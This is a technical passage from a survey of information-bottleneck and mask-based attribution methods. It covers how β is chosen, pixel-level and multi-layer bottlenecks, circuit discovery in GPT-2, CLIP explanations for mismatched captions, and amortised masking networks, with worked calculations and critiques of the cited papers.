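For ResNet-50, β = 10/k is only about 0.000025, because the information term is a sum over all features. At this setting, the information term adds 0.98 nats to the loss, about as much as lowering the probability of the correct class from 100% to 38% would.

The accuracy figures given earlier drop sharply at β = 100/k, where the mask also removes evidence for the correct class. From about 1,000/k upwards, the mask discards everything, so the map is uniform and the probability of the correct class drops to zero. The map at 0.1/k looks much like the one at 1/k. At 0.01/k, the penalty is so weak that the average information rises from its starting value of 2.500 nats to 3.174.

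No single value of β suits every image, as a simplified calculation shows. If the mask discards everything and the classifier then guesses evenly among 1,000 classes, the cross-entropy is ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats. Keeping the evidence is therefore worthwhile only if it adds less than that to the loss. Suppose that one image needs an average of 0.03 nats per feature for a correct prediction, and a more cluttered one needs 0.09. At β = 100/k, keeping the evidence adds 3 nats to the loss for the first image and 9 for the second, so the optimisation keeps it in the first and discards it in the second. At 10/k, it adds only 0.3 and 0.9 nats, so both predictions stay correct, but the weaker pressure may leave unnecessary information in the first mask. The real trade-off is gradual, but the masked classifier still got 43% of images right at 100/k, which is consistent with that value being too strong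 for some images and not for others.

One could fit masks at several values of β for each image and keep the largest β that preserves the prediction, much as Fong and colleagues try several mask areas. With five values, this would take 500 evaluations. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, instead limit how far the model's output may move and let the weight adjust during the optimisation. The limit must still be chosen, but it applies directly to the prediction and is easier to interpret than β. For models that match images with text, *TIB* (2026) uses a variance predicted for each sample to change how strongly the optimisation adjusts the mask.

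### When several masks are equally good

Two similar dogs in a photograph can be redundant, like features A and B earlier, so a mask that keeps only the left dog can have the same loss as one that keeps only the right dog. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that the Per-Sample Bottleneck may discard some of the evidence when there are several instances of an object.

Whether this happens depends on the penalty and on how the later layers combine the evidence. Suppose two features are each one standard deviation from their means, and the later layers add up their signals and need a total λ of 0.8. Keeping one feature at 0.8 incurs an information penalty of 2.09 bits. Keeping both at 0.4 incurs 0.39 bits each, or 0.78 in total, so splitting λ between them gives a lower penalty. If the later layers instead take the larger of the two signals, one feature has to reach 0.8 on its own. Keeping the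 other would only add to the penalty, so the optimisation drops it.

A penalty on mask size is the same for one feature at 0.8 as for two at 0.4, so the choice between them depends on the other parts of the objective. Fixed-area masks push entries towards 0 or 1, which makes a small mask hard to split between two objects, but a larger area can include the second. Fong and colleagues show pictures with several impalas or spiders in which the evidence accumulates as the area grows. Exact search for the smallest sufficient set has no area setting to increase. When De Cao and colleagues applied it to a model that compares how often two digits occur in a sequence, it kept a single digit.

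The Per-Sample Bottleneck always starts from the same α, so differences between runs come from the random noise. Schulz and colleagues say that the maps may vary slightly even for a single object, but they don't quantify the variation. Larger differences seem likely when evidence is redundant, because the noise could decide which of two equivalent regions the mask keeps. Fixing the random seed makes a map repeatable but no less arbitrary. Comparing maps from several seeds would at least reveal the variation, and at 100 evaluations per run this is practical for a handful of images.

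Gradient descent may also miss the best mask. De Cao and colleagues measured how often this happens on a small sentiment classifier, using sentences of up to 25 words so that they could find the smallest sufficient set of words by exact search. They fitted a mask to each sentence separately, with a penalty on the number of words kept. The mask was optimal for 33% of the sentences, compared with 9% when they estimated the gradients in a different way. Most of the misses were probably close, since the words the better method kept overlapped well with an optimal set (an F₁ score of 81%, where 100% is a perfect match).

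Their masks differ from the Per-Sample Bottleneck's, so the 33% does not carry over directly. But a mask with 401,408 entries has a much larger space to search, and nobody can check the result against an exact answer. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) searches over masks with a fixed number of regions and returns the best candidate found within a set number of model evaluations, without claiming that it is optimal. Choosing 20 of 100 regions already gives about 5 × 10²⁰ possible masks.

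Some evidence suggests that the search's starting point need not matter much. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* reports equivalent pictures whether the search removes evidence from the full image or adds evidence to an image that has none. However, two searches can produce equivalent pictures that both leave out evidence the model used.

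## Where the noise is put: hidden layers, the input or several layers at once

The Per-Sample Bottleneck adds noise at one hidden layer, which the user has to choose. In VGG-16, a position in the first layer depends on only 3 × 3 pixels, so a map made there can have the same resolution as the input image. But nine pixels can show little more than an edge or a patch of colour, so the layer has no feature for a face or a broom that a mask could keep while removing the rest. In the last convolutional layer, a position can depend on 196 × 196 of the 224 × 224 pixels, and the features respond to much larger patterns. However, the grid there has only 14 × 14 positions, so each score has to cover 16 × 16 pixels.

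At any of these layers, the optimisation masks hidden features rather than pixels. Enlarging the grid to the size of the image only displays the result, and the method does not check whether covering those pixels would have the same effect. According to Zhang and colleagues, moving the bottleneck towards the input reduces the error from enlarging the grid but worsens the overestimate of the information, which is why the broom faded from the map in their experiment. The layer that Schulz and colleagues use in VGG-16, with its 28 × 28 grid, is at an intermediate depth.

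Enlarging the grid also assumes that a position in the hidden layer corresponds to the same position in the input. This is roughly true of convolutional networks but not of recurrent ones, which read a text word by word and keep a summary of the earlier words. Zhang and colleagues trained a recurrent network to classify film reviews and put the bottleneck after its last layer. In the review they show, the method gave high scores to nearly all the words, probably because the hidden state at each word also holds information about the earlier ones.

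### Moving the bottleneck to the input

Applying the same noise formula directly to the pixels would make the information estimate treat neighbouring pixels as independent, although they are often almost identical. Zhang and colleagues' method, InputIBA, therefore uses a deeper layer, where the estimate is more reasonable, to guide the search for a pixel mask. It has three steps for each image.

1. Fit the Per-Sample Bottleneck at a hidden layer. This gives a mask λ* and a noisy version of the activations, Z*.
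2. Find a mask λ_G for the pixels such that the masked image, after passing through the early layers, produces activations with the same distribution as Z*.
3. Fit a final pixel mask Λ with the usual loss, but charge for information relative to the result of step 2.

Step 2 compares two distributions that have no convenient formula but are easy to sample from, so Zhang and colleagues use adversarial training. A small second network, the discriminator, learns to tell samples of Z* from the activations that masked images produce, while training adjusts the pixel mask and the mean and spread of its noise to make the two harder to tell apart. This reduces the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In this step, the class label affects the pixel mask only through Z*.

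In step 3, let s again be the number of standard deviations by which a pixel differs from its mean. The cost of the pixel in nats is

ln[(1 − λ_GΛ)/(1 − Λ)] + [(1 − Λ)² + s²(Λ − λ_GΛ)²] / [2(1 − λ_GΛ)²] − ½.

For a pixel with Λ = 0.5 and s = 2, the penalty is 1.18 bits if step 2 blocked the pixel completely (λ_G = 0), 0.50 bits at λ_G = 0.5, 0.04 bits at λ_G = 0.9, and zero if step 2 let the pixel through unchanged. The final mask can therefore let through the pixels that step 2 kept with little or no added penalty, while any other pixel has to improve the prediction enough to outweigh its full penalty.

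This reduction changes what the bit count means. The upper bound on mutual information requires comparing Z with a distribution that is the same for all inputs, but here the mean of the comparison distribution includes the image itself. If step 2 let every pixel through, the whole image could pass with a count of zero bits. A count of zero for a pixel therefore no longer implies that the classifier can do without it, and one has to read the mask Λ instead.

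The result is finer because the mask has an entry for each of the 50,176 pixel positions, 64 times as many as the hidden grid has, and does not have to be enlarged. In step 3 the classifier also makes its prediction from the masked image, so the optimisation tests the pixels directly. The method also works for the recurrent network, where it picked out the relevant words in the same film review.

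Zhang and colleagues measured how well the maps fit boxes that people had drawn around the objects in 1,000 photographs. InputIBA scored 0.476 and the hidden-layer bottleneck 0.356, where 1 is a perfect fit. Part of this gain must come from resolution alone, because an enlarged 28 × 28 grid spills over the edge of a small object even when the right positions score highest. Removing the highest-scoring pixels first reduced the class probability much faster with InputIBA (a deletion score of 0.045 against 0.090, where lower is better), but restoring them first gave nearly the same insertion score for both methods (0.710 and 0.713).

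The extra steps are slow. One map for VGG-16 takes 24 seconds on a single graphics card, so 1,000 maps take almost seven hours. The hidden mask needs only 10 updates and the final mask 60, so most of the time presumably goes into the adversarial training, which starts again for every image. Zhang and colleagues concede that the method is both slow and complex.

It also still requires a choice of layer for step 1. If the hidden mask keeps only one of two similar dogs, step 2 looks for pixels that reproduce that choice, and step 3 applies the full penalty to the pixels of the other dog. The finer map can then trace the first dog's outline precisely and still omit the second dog.

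### One mask for several layers

In convolutional networks, later layers give coarser maps, but a standard vision transformer keeps the same resolution at every layer. It cuts the image into patches, often of 16 × 16 pixels, and represents each patch by a vector called a token. The layers pass information between tokens through attention without changing the number of tokens, so a 224 × 224 image cut into 16 × 16 patches has a 14 × 14 grid of tokens at every layer.

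The choice of layer also affects which parts of an image the map highlights. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers*, fitted the Per-Sample Bottleneck at different layers of the same transformer. In one photograph, the map from an early layer highlighted a barrel, while maps from later layers highlighted parts of the wheels. In another, the highlighting moved from a person holding a racket to the racket. The further apart two layers were, the less similar their maps.

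They then counted how often each layer gave the best map for an image, judged by the insertion and deletion scores. Each layer was best for roughly the same number of images, so no layer is a safe default. This is weaker evidence that each image has its own best layer, because chance would produce the same result if all layers were about equally good. Combining the maps from several layers improved the scores, but only for images the classifier was confident about, and it requires a separate optimisation for each layer.

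Their own method, CoIBA, puts a bottleneck at each of several consecutive layers and fits a single mask for all of them:

Z_l = λR′_l + (1 − λ)ε_l.

Here R′_l is the activation that layer l computes from the noisy output of the previous bottleneck, and the noise ε_l has the mean and variance of that layer's normal activations. All the bottlenecks share one mask λ, which Hong and colleagues call the universal damping ratio. If the model needs a patch at layer 5 but not at layer 10, the mask still has to let it through at both, so the map keeps evidence that a search at layer 10 alone would discard.

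The mask also has one entry per patch, which applies to all channels of that patch's token. In the base-size model, this reduces the mask from 150,528 entries to 196. Separate entries for each channel would make little sense in a mask shared across layers, because channel 7 at one layer has no particular relation to channel 7 at the next. The optimisation otherwise follows the per-sample procedure.

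### The bound behind the shared mask

Charging for information at every layer would require a separate β for each. Hong and colleagues avoid this by claiming that the information passing through the first bottleneck is at least as large as the average over all of them:

I[R₁;Z₁] ≥ (1/L) · Σ I[Z_{l−1};Z_l],

where L is the number of bottlenecks and Z₀ is R₁. The loss then needs only the information term for the first bottleneck and one β. They argue that each injection of noise leaves less information for the next layer to pass on, but give no proof.

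The inequality does not hold in general. It fails in the earlier example of 512 identical Gaussian channels with λ = 0.5 if we add a second bottleneck after a layer that changes nothing. The first bottleneck passes 4.5 bits about its input. The second passes about 86 bits about its input, because that input contains 512 independent noise values, which also count as information. The average is about 45 bits, ten times the supposed bound.

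This matters less in practice because CoIBA minimises the usual Gaussian estimate of the information rather than its true value, and in this example the estimate for the first bottleneck is 327 bits, well above the average. Hong and colleagues also report better insertion and deletion scores with the single term than with a sum over layers. The single term seems a useful simplification, but its justification is experimental.

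Hong and colleagues also claim that whatever CoIBA discards is unnecessary at every targeted layer. The shared mask supports this, because if λ is close to zero for a patch and the prediction stays the same, the noisy model doesn't need that token at any of these layers. But in the base-size model the bottlenecks start at layer 4, after attention has already passed information between the patches. A single attention layer can make every token depend on every pixel of the image, so the pixels under a discarded patch can still contribute to the prediction, as in VGG-16.

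### How much the shared mask helps

Hong and colleagues tested CoIBA on ten transformers with 6,000 ImageNet photographs, and it had the best insertion and deletion scores on all ten. For the base-size model, in percent:

| | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck at one layer | 17.23 | 59.06 | 0.060 |
| CoIBA | 13.01 | 62.58 | 0.062 |

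The extra bottlenecks take almost no additional time, because every update has to run the later layers anyway.

In this comparison, the single-layer method always used layer 6 and had a separate mask entry for each channel. Some of CoIBA's advantage comes from using one entry per patch instead, since this change also improved the single-layer method on images that the classifier was unsure about. The number of layers also matters, since stopping the bottlenecks at layer 6 instead of layer 12 worsened the deletion score from 16.8 to 27.9 on images that the classifier was very confident about. Hong and colleagues chose layers 4 to 12 by comparing such scores, so a user of another model would still have to choose a range, although starting at layer 2 or 6 instead of 4 gave similar results.

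FunnyBirds tests explanations against known answers. Its artificial images show birds assembled from separate parts, so an experimenter can remove a beak or a wing and measure its effect. CoIBA scored 89.8 overall, compared with 80.8 for the single-layer bottleneck. Most of the difference came from testing whether the map changes appropriately when the explanation is for a different class, where CoIBA scored 98.2 and the single-layer method 71.7. The single-layer method did slightly better on the tests of whether a map includes all the important parts. In the separate object-box test, its maps also fitted the boxes better on the base-size model (0.297 against 0.248), though CoIBA did better on most of the other transformers.

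The main text gives β = 1, but a table of settings in the supplement gives β = 10. Only β = 1 seems usable. Among images that the base-size model originally classified correctly, the masked model got 98.8% right at β = 1 and 15.2% at β = 10. At β = 1, it also got 88.8% of the originally misclassified images right, so, as with ResNet-50, the map for the correct class does not explain these mistakes.

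### Masks on components of the network

So far, each mask entry has belonged to a place in the input or in a hidden grid. An entry can instead control a component of the network, wherever in the input that component is active. In a language model, the components may be attention heads, which move information between words, or MLPs, which process each word's representation separately. Such a mask shows which components the model uses, but not which words mattered. Researchers call a set of components that is sufficient for a task a circuit.

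*IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu and colleagues, 2025) applies the bottleneck formula to the output of each attention head, with one mask entry λ_i per head.

They studied GPT-2, an early language model, on two tasks. One is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The other gives the model a sentence about a war that began in 1741 and asks for the last two digits of the year in which it ended, which must be greater than 41. The loss penalises any difference between the output of the noisy model and that of the original, averaged over the prompts of the task, plus β times the information term. The divergence for one component has the same formula as before. (Their condensed version of the sum over components takes the logarithm of a negative number, so it can't be right as printed.)

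The index i refers only to the component, so all prompts for a task share the same λ_i. The optimisation fits these values in 1,300 passes through the whole set of prompts. IBCircuit therefore learns one mask for a whole task, which is a third option alongside fitting a mask to each example and training a network to predict it. Afterwards, Bian and colleagues keep only the components with the largest λ_i.

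They can also give each connection between two components its own entry. On both tasks, the connections that IBCircuit selected preserved the model's behaviour better than an equally small number selected by two existing methods, one of which, ACDC, tests connections one at a time. The results for heads were less consistent, and on the task about years ACDC did better when the circuit was small. Bian and colleagues suggest that the search is harder on this task because it has many correct answers.

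They also replaced the information term with a penalty on the number of open entries. On the task about years, this produced clearly worse circuits, except those with fewer than about 20 heads, so penalizing information helped, at least on this task. In the evaluation of the final circuits, the discarded components received activations from altered prompts instead of noise, for example prompts with other names in place of Mary and John. The mask therefore still worked with a different replacement value from the one used to fit it.

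### What a shared mask can miss

A shared mask has to suit the average example. Suppose keeping a certain head adds 0.1 to the loss through the information term, and removing it adds 1 on every prompt that depends on it. A shared mask keeps the head only if more than 10% of the prompts depend on it. If 5% do, the mask removes the head and the circuit is wrong for those prompts, although a mask fitted to any one of them would keep it.

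A mask that is the same for every example can't reveal any one example's class through its shape. But training may still select components that favour the right kind of answer for the task as a whole, so the circuit they form can behave differently from the full model.

### Ranking components at every size

In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) also learn one set of scores per task, but without noise or an information penalty. Their replacement values come from a contrasting prompt. A component with mask entry α outputs α times its activation on the original prompt plus (1 − α) times its activation on the contrasting prompt.

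Each training step draws a budget k at random, between 1 and one less than the number of components. The method adds the same constant c to all scores, choosing c so that the mask entries, sigmoid(score + c), add up to k. It then measures the loss with this mask and adjusts the scores. With three components scored 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives entries of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every entry rises with the budget, so the components in a small circuit are also part of every larger one. The Russian dolls in the paper's title refer to this nesting.

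Fong and colleagues also set the size of the mask in advance, but they fit a separate mask for each size. Here, one training run produces a ranking that can be cut off at any size. Arora and colleagues estimate that training a separate mask for each size with two older methods takes about 50 times as much computation.

Their main result comes from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods for finding circuits on several language models and tasks. When they wrote, their method was first on its leaderboard with an average score of 5.6, and the runner-up had 1.95. The benchmark measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the contrasting one when only the selected connections remain intact. The score is this preference as a fraction of the full model's, averaged over circuit sizes, so a circuit that matched the full model at every size would score about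 1. A score of 5.6 means that the preference is on average more than five times as strong as the full model's. The circuits are therefore very effective at producing the right answer but don't closely reproduce the original computation.

Arora and colleagues point out that this score can exceed 1 and favours large circuits. They therefore add a measure that is based only on whether the right answer stays ahead and that gives more weight to small circuits. By this measure, their method does better than Integrated Gradients, a common gradient-based attribution method, for some types of component and slightly worse for others.

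The same algorithm can also work on a single example. In an appendix, Arora and colleagues apply it to the 196 patches of one photograph of a dog and a cat, replacing discarded patches with their average colour. The run took 2,000 steps and about 30 seconds. Keeping the top 2% of patches was enough to make the dog's breed the most likely class. For language models, they leave scores for individual examples to future work and propose training a network to produce them, which would make the method amortised.

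## Image–text models, where there is no class label to preserve

CLIP, a widely used model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, compares images with text instead of sorting them into fixed classes. One encoder turns the image into a vector, and another turns the caption into a vector with the same number of dimensions. The output is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The first term of the bottleneck loss must be replaced because CLIP has no correct label whose probability a mask could preserve.

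Wang, Rudner and Wilson (2023), in *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution*, use the other half of the pair. To explain the image, they look for the least image information that still matches the caption. To explain the caption, they do the reverse. The two objectives are

max I(Z_image; E_text) − β_image · I(Z_image; X_image),

max I(Z_text; E_image) − β_text · I(Z_text; X_text),

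where Z is the noisy hidden layer of one encoder and E is the embedding from the other encoder, which has no mask. Each encoder has its own mask, β, noise level and layer.

### From mutual information to cosine similarity

The first term is again intractable, so Wang and colleagues approximate the distribution of the caption's embedding given Z. They use a Gaussian with variance 1, centred on g(Z), the embedding that the rest of the image encoder computes from the noisy layer. Its log density is −½‖E − g(Z)‖² plus a constant. Both embeddings have length 1, so the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos(E, g(Z)), and the log density is the cosine similarity plus a constant. The mask therefore maximises

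average of cos(E, g(Z)) − β · (information term).

This objective involves only one caption, unlike cross-entropy, which depends on the probabilities of all classes. A feature that brings the image closer to every caption therefore counts as much as one specific to this caption.

The noise is also simpler than in the method of Schulz and colleagues. Every feature gets noise with mean 0 and the same standard deviation σ, which the user sets, and the information term compares Z with a Gaussian of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This avoids estimating statistics from thousands of images, but the noise matches that Gaussian only if σ = 1. With σ = 2, the information term for a feature with activation 0 is 0.81 nats when the mask blocks the feature completely, and zero at λ = 0.5, where the remaining noise has standard deviation 1. A score of zero would therefore no longer mean that the mask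 blocks the feature.

The search is the same as in the Per-Sample Bottleneck. Wang and colleagues report that it takes about 100 forward passes and 1.2 seconds per image–text pair, compared with 2,304 passes and 7.8 seconds for RISE, which tries random masks.

Their main test keeps only the parts of the input that a map scores highly and records how far the similarity falls, counting any rise as zero. On 2,000 pairs from Conceptual Captions, a collection of web images with captions, this "confidence drop" for images was 1.11% for the bottleneck and 1.12% for RISE. For captions, some methods that try many masks did better. Keeping only the highest-scoring words raised the similarity for 47% of captions with Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling, but for 39% with the bottleneck. Wang and colleagues say this is because captions are short enough for such methods to try every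 possible mask. On chest X-rays, the bottleneck's maps overlapped with the marked findings by 22.6%, against 21.7% for the best alternative. The bottleneck's leads are small, and the similarity tests favour it somewhat because they measure the quantity that its masks are fitted to raise.

Wang and colleagues found that the maps sometimes covered only part of the relevant object and that they depended on the layer, the noise level and β. They suggest choosing these settings with a test that retrains the model. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), who propose a gradient-based alternative in *Grad-ECLIP*, argue that having so many settings limits the method's practical use.

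### Removing the noise and β

In *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) object that the sampled noise makes maps vary between runs and that changing β can change them completely. They also want scores that can be negative. In one of their pictures, the multimodal bottleneck highlighted a cat's face even though the subject was a dog.

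Their method replaces the mask with a single number λ for the whole layer, so that Z = λz + ε, where z is the layer's original activation. It then shrinks the noise to zero, which leaves Z = λz. There is nothing left to search for. The method raises λ from 0 to 1 in ten steps and adds up how much each feature contributes to the change in similarity:

score of feature j = z_j · ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂Z_j dλ,

where S is the cosine similarity that the later layers produce from Z = λz. The scores add up to the difference between the similarity with the full layer and with a layer of zeros.

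For example, let S = min(z₁ + z₂, 1), with both features equal to 1. The features are redundant, like A and B earlier. As λ rises, S reaches 1 at λ = 0.5 and stays there, and each feature gets a score of ½. A search for a small mask could have dropped one of them. If instead S = z₁ − 0.5z₂, the scores are 1 and −0.5, so the map can also show evidence against the match.

This removes the random noise, β and the mask itself, leaving the formula of Integrated Gradients, applied to a hidden layer with zeros as the replacement values. It is hard to see this as a bottleneck. Zhu and colleagues derive an upper bound of λ²z²/(2σ²) nats for the information in one feature. For z = 1 and λ = 0.5, this is 12.5 nats at σ = 0.1 and 1,250 nats at σ = 0.01, and it grows without limit as the noise disappears. Without noise, a feature at half strength keeps all its information, like the dimmed pixel. The scores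 therefore measure how the similarity responds to dimming the layer, not how little information the model needs.

In experiments on Conceptual Captions, the new method's confidence drop was 0.27 for text and 0.94 for images, compared with 1.71 and 1.12 for the older multimodal bottleneck. The new method also processed 2.4 to 3.1 times as many pairs per second across the three datasets tested. Its advantage on images depends on the older method's β, which was set to 0.1 for this comparison. In an appendix with results for β = 0.01, the older method had the lower image drop on all three datasets, including 0.87 on Conceptual Captions. The new method kept its advantage on text at every β tested.

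The user still has to choose the layer and the number of steps. On ImageNet, the text drop (lower is better) was 0.42 at layer 9 but 3.50 at layer 5. The number of steps should affect only how precisely the sum approximates the integral, yet going from 10 to 20 steps on Conceptual Captions raised the text drop from 0.27 to 0.47. Some of the method's advantage may therefore come from approximation error.

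### When the caption does not fit the image

Both bottleneck methods assume that the caption describes the image. If a caption mentions an umbrella and the photograph has none, the multimodal bottleneck still keeps whatever features slightly raise the similarity between image and caption. Huang, Liu and Jiao, who introduce the Tempered Information Bottleneck in *TIB*, call the result a forced explanation. Rescaling a map to a fixed range makes the problem harder to notice, because the strongest of several weak scores then looks as bright as real evidence. Mismatched pairs are common in data from the web. Huang and colleagues cite a finding that more than half of the clips and captions in some large video datasets do not match.

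CLIP often responds to a mismatch between a caption and an image. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (2024) gives signed scores to pairs of caption parts and image regions, and these scores are often negative when the caption names one object and the region shows another. A bottleneck's scores cannot be negative, so for a mismatched caption and image it could at best produce a map close to zero everywhere.

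Huang and colleagues trace forced explanations to the term that rewards a match. They treat a dataset as a mixture with a fraction φ of aligned content and split the mutual information between the representation Z and the other half of the pair, Y:

I(Z;Y) = φ · I_aligned + (1 − φ) · I_misaligned + I(Z;Y;S).

S is the hidden state that determines whether the content is aligned, and the last term is the dependence that this state introduces. Maximising the left side also rewards accidental correlations in the misaligned content. However, this argument describes one representation for a whole dataset, while a mask fitted to one pair shares no capacity with other pairs. The loss still gives the match the same weight for every pair, however badly the caption fits, so this part of the argument clearly applies to masks too.

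### A variance for each pair

The tempered bottleneck changes that weight. A small branch of the network reads the hidden activations and outputs one variance σ² for the pair. With the squared distance as the measure of misfit, the loss is

(d/2) · ln σ² + (1/2σ²) · ‖y − g(Z)‖² + β · (information term),

where y is the other half's embedding, d is the number of entries in it, and the squared distance is an average over the noisy copies. A larger σ² reduces the weight of the misfit, and the logarithm stops σ² from growing without limit. Setting the derivative with respect to σ² to zero gives σ² = ‖y − g(Z)‖²/d, so a pair with twice the squared error gets half the weight.

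The paper also allows other similarity measures in place of the negative squared distance. But with a positive cosine similarity substituted directly, the loss has no minimum, because it keeps falling as σ² approaches zero.

*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2022) shows that, in ordinary training, weighting by 1/σ² gives less and less weight to examples that the network fits badly at first, so training can get stuck at a poor fit. The tempered method uses that paper's remedy, which multiplies the first two terms of the loss by σ^(2α) and treats this factor as a constant when computing gradients. At α = 0 the variance has its full effect on the weight, and at α = 1 the misfit has the same weight for every pair. At α = 0.5, a pair with twice the squared error gets 71% of the weight. This affects its mask in the same way as raising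 β by 41%, so the method in effect chooses a separate β for each pair.

This effect may be mild for real pairs. If the embeddings have length 1, cosine similarities of 0.3 and 0.1 give squared distances of 1.4 and 1.8. At α = 0.5, the worse pair would still get 88% of the better pair's weight, assuming the variance is at its best value.

The variance also sets the strength of the noise in Z = λf + σ(1 − λ)ε, where f is the original activation. An unreliable pair therefore gets stronger noise wherever the mask closes. But because the noise level now depends on the input, the noise can carry information about it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this possible leak when they combine their variance with the narrowing method. The leak is limited to one number per pair, although the later layers could estimate that number well from thousands of masked features.

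The method is still per-sample, optimising the mask and the variance together for each image–text pair in ten steps, with five noisy copies, β = 0.1 and the bottleneck at layer 9. Fitting the variance separately for each pair is important because the branch that produces it receives only the half of the pair that the map explains. If the branch were trained only once, it would give a photograph the same variance with any caption. Fitting it for each pair lets the caption affect the variance through the loss.

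The learning rate is 0.01, a hundredth of the value in the Per-Sample Bottleneck. That method optimizes the mask entries directly, starting from 5. If this one did the same, ten steps would lower them only to about 4.9, and the mask would stay almost fully open. But the paper describes a branch that outputs the mask, and changing many weights at once can move the mask further. Anyone who reimplements the method should check how far the mask moves.

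### How well the tempered bottleneck works

Huang and colleagues tested the method on RefCOCO, a dataset that links phrases to regions of an image. They made two altered versions of each caption. One leaves out one to three parts, such as an object or an attribute, and the other replaces one part with another from the same category or with a synonym. The score is the area that the map and the true region share, as a percentage of the area that either covers. These are the means and standard deviations over five random seeds:

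| Caption | Multimodal bottleneck | Narrowing bottleneck | Tempered bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.20 ± 2.18 | 11.96 ± 2.05 | 16.26 ± 1.02 |
| Parts left out | 11.76 ± 2.12 | 9.72 ± 2.01 | 14.21 ± 1.01 |
| Part replaced | 8.73 ± 2.08 | 7.08 ± 1.98 | 11.83 ± 1.00 |

The tempered bottleneck had the highest overlap of the nine methods tested for every type of caption. Its lead over the older multimodal bottleneck was 14% on the original captions and 36% on captions with a replaced part. The lead on the original captions was smaller than one standard deviation of the multimodal bottleneck's overlap.

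However, this test does not measure whether a method avoids forced explanations. A method that correctly returned an empty map for a false caption would score zero, while one that still found the original object would score well. The test also rescales each map to run from 0 to 1 before thresholding it at 0.5, so even a very faint map produces a region. The results show that the tempered bottleneck finds the right region more often despite an altered caption, but the only evidence that it suppresses the map when image and caption are completely mismatched is a set of example pictures.

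There is better evidence that the variance detects unreliable pairs. It was higher for altered captions than for the originals, and ranking pairs by variance came close to ranking them by actual attribution error. Huang and colleagues also checked whether the variance merely detects difficult captions. They had a language model rewrite captions in vaguer words that still fitted the image, for example changing "A busy bus station" to a description of a transit hub and its travellers. With more optimisation steps, the variance fell for these captions but stayed high for false ones. A difficult but correct caption may therefore still look unreliable after only a few steps.

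The variance seems to help with more than detecting mismatches. When Huang and colleagues fixed it at one value, the share of pairs whose similarity rose after masking fell by 4.19 points for the original captions and 4.05 points for those with a replaced part. If the variance helped only by detecting mismatches, the share should have fallen much less for the original captions.

The tempered bottleneck was not the best on every measure. On Conceptual Captions, its confidence drop for text was 1.10, compared with 0.90 for the multimodal bottleneck, and on RefCOCO its image drop was 0.74, compared with 0.72 for the narrowing method. Huang and colleagues ran these comparisons themselves, with β = 0.1 as the default. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the older method did worse at that setting than at 0.01.

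Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. Wang and colleagues report a text drop of 1.06 for the multimodal bottleneck on Conceptual Captions, while Zhu and colleagues report 1.71 and Huang and colleagues report 0.90. The narrowing method scores 0.27 in its own paper and 1.13 in *TIB*, so its ranking against the multimodal bottleneck reverses. All three papers use the same type of CLIP model, so the choice of image–text pairs, the settings and the masking details must account for much of the difference.

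## Training a network to predict masks for a fixed model

The per-sample methods solve a new optimisation problem for every input x:

minimise over m: loss(f(x masked by m)) + β · cost(m),

where f is the fixed model and the cost is the mask's size or its information in bits. An amortised method replaces m with the output of an explainer network g, which has weights φ, and solves one problem for a whole training set:

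minimise over φ: average over x of [loss(f(x masked by g(x))) + β · cost(g(x))].

Each training step computes masks for a batch of examples, runs the masked examples through f, and backpropagates the loss through f and the masks to update φ. The weights of f never change. The explainer network can take either the input or the hidden states that f computes from it.

On the training examples, the masks that g predicts can't have a lower average loss than the best possible mask for each example, because a per-sample search could also choose any mask that g outputs. The network can only do better than the search where the search gets stuck at a poor mask.

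### A masking network for photographs

Dabkowski and Gal built an early version of this for image classifiers. Their objective for a mask m and a class c combines preservation and deletion:

λ₁ · roughness(m) + λ₂ · area(m) − log f_c(kept region) + λ₃ · f_c(image without that region)^λ₄.

Here f_c is the probability of class c. The exponent λ₄, which is 0.3 in the ImageNet experiments, keeps the last term from becoming negligible when the probability is small. With λ₃ = 5, lowering that probability from 1% to 0.1% reduces the loss by 0.63, compared with 0.045 without the exponent.

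The other printed weights don't fit the printed definitions. The area is an average between 0 and 1 and λ₂ is 0.001, so a mask that lets the whole image through adds only 0.001 to the loss. The roughness is a sum over all pairs of neighbouring entries and λ₁ is 10, so a sharp-edged open square of 20 × 20 entries adds 800. Training with these values should give uniform masks. The published masks are sharp, so the code presumably scales the terms differently.

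The explainer network is a U-Net, which shrinks an image to a coarse grid of features and then builds a fine grid from it, reusing the features from each resolution. The first half is a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, with fixed weights. The network also takes a class as input. It learns a vector for each class and weakens the coarse features at positions that do not match the input class's vector.

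When training always supplied the correct class, the network ignored the class and marked the dominant object. Dabkowski and Gal therefore supplied a wrong class 30% of the time and applied only the area penalty in those cases, which teaches the network to return an empty mask. In one of their examples, the mask for "street sign" is empty because the photograph contains no street sign. This avoids the forced explanations that Huang and colleagues found in image–text models. However, the classifier plays no part in these training steps, so even if it mistakes something in the photograph for a street sign, training still pushes the mask towards empty. An empty mask may therefore reflect the dataset's labels and does not prove that the classifier found no evidence for the class.

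They also varied the replacement values so that the network could not adapt to any single one. Half of the time, they replaced the withheld region with a blurred copy of the image, and otherwise with a random colour with added noise.

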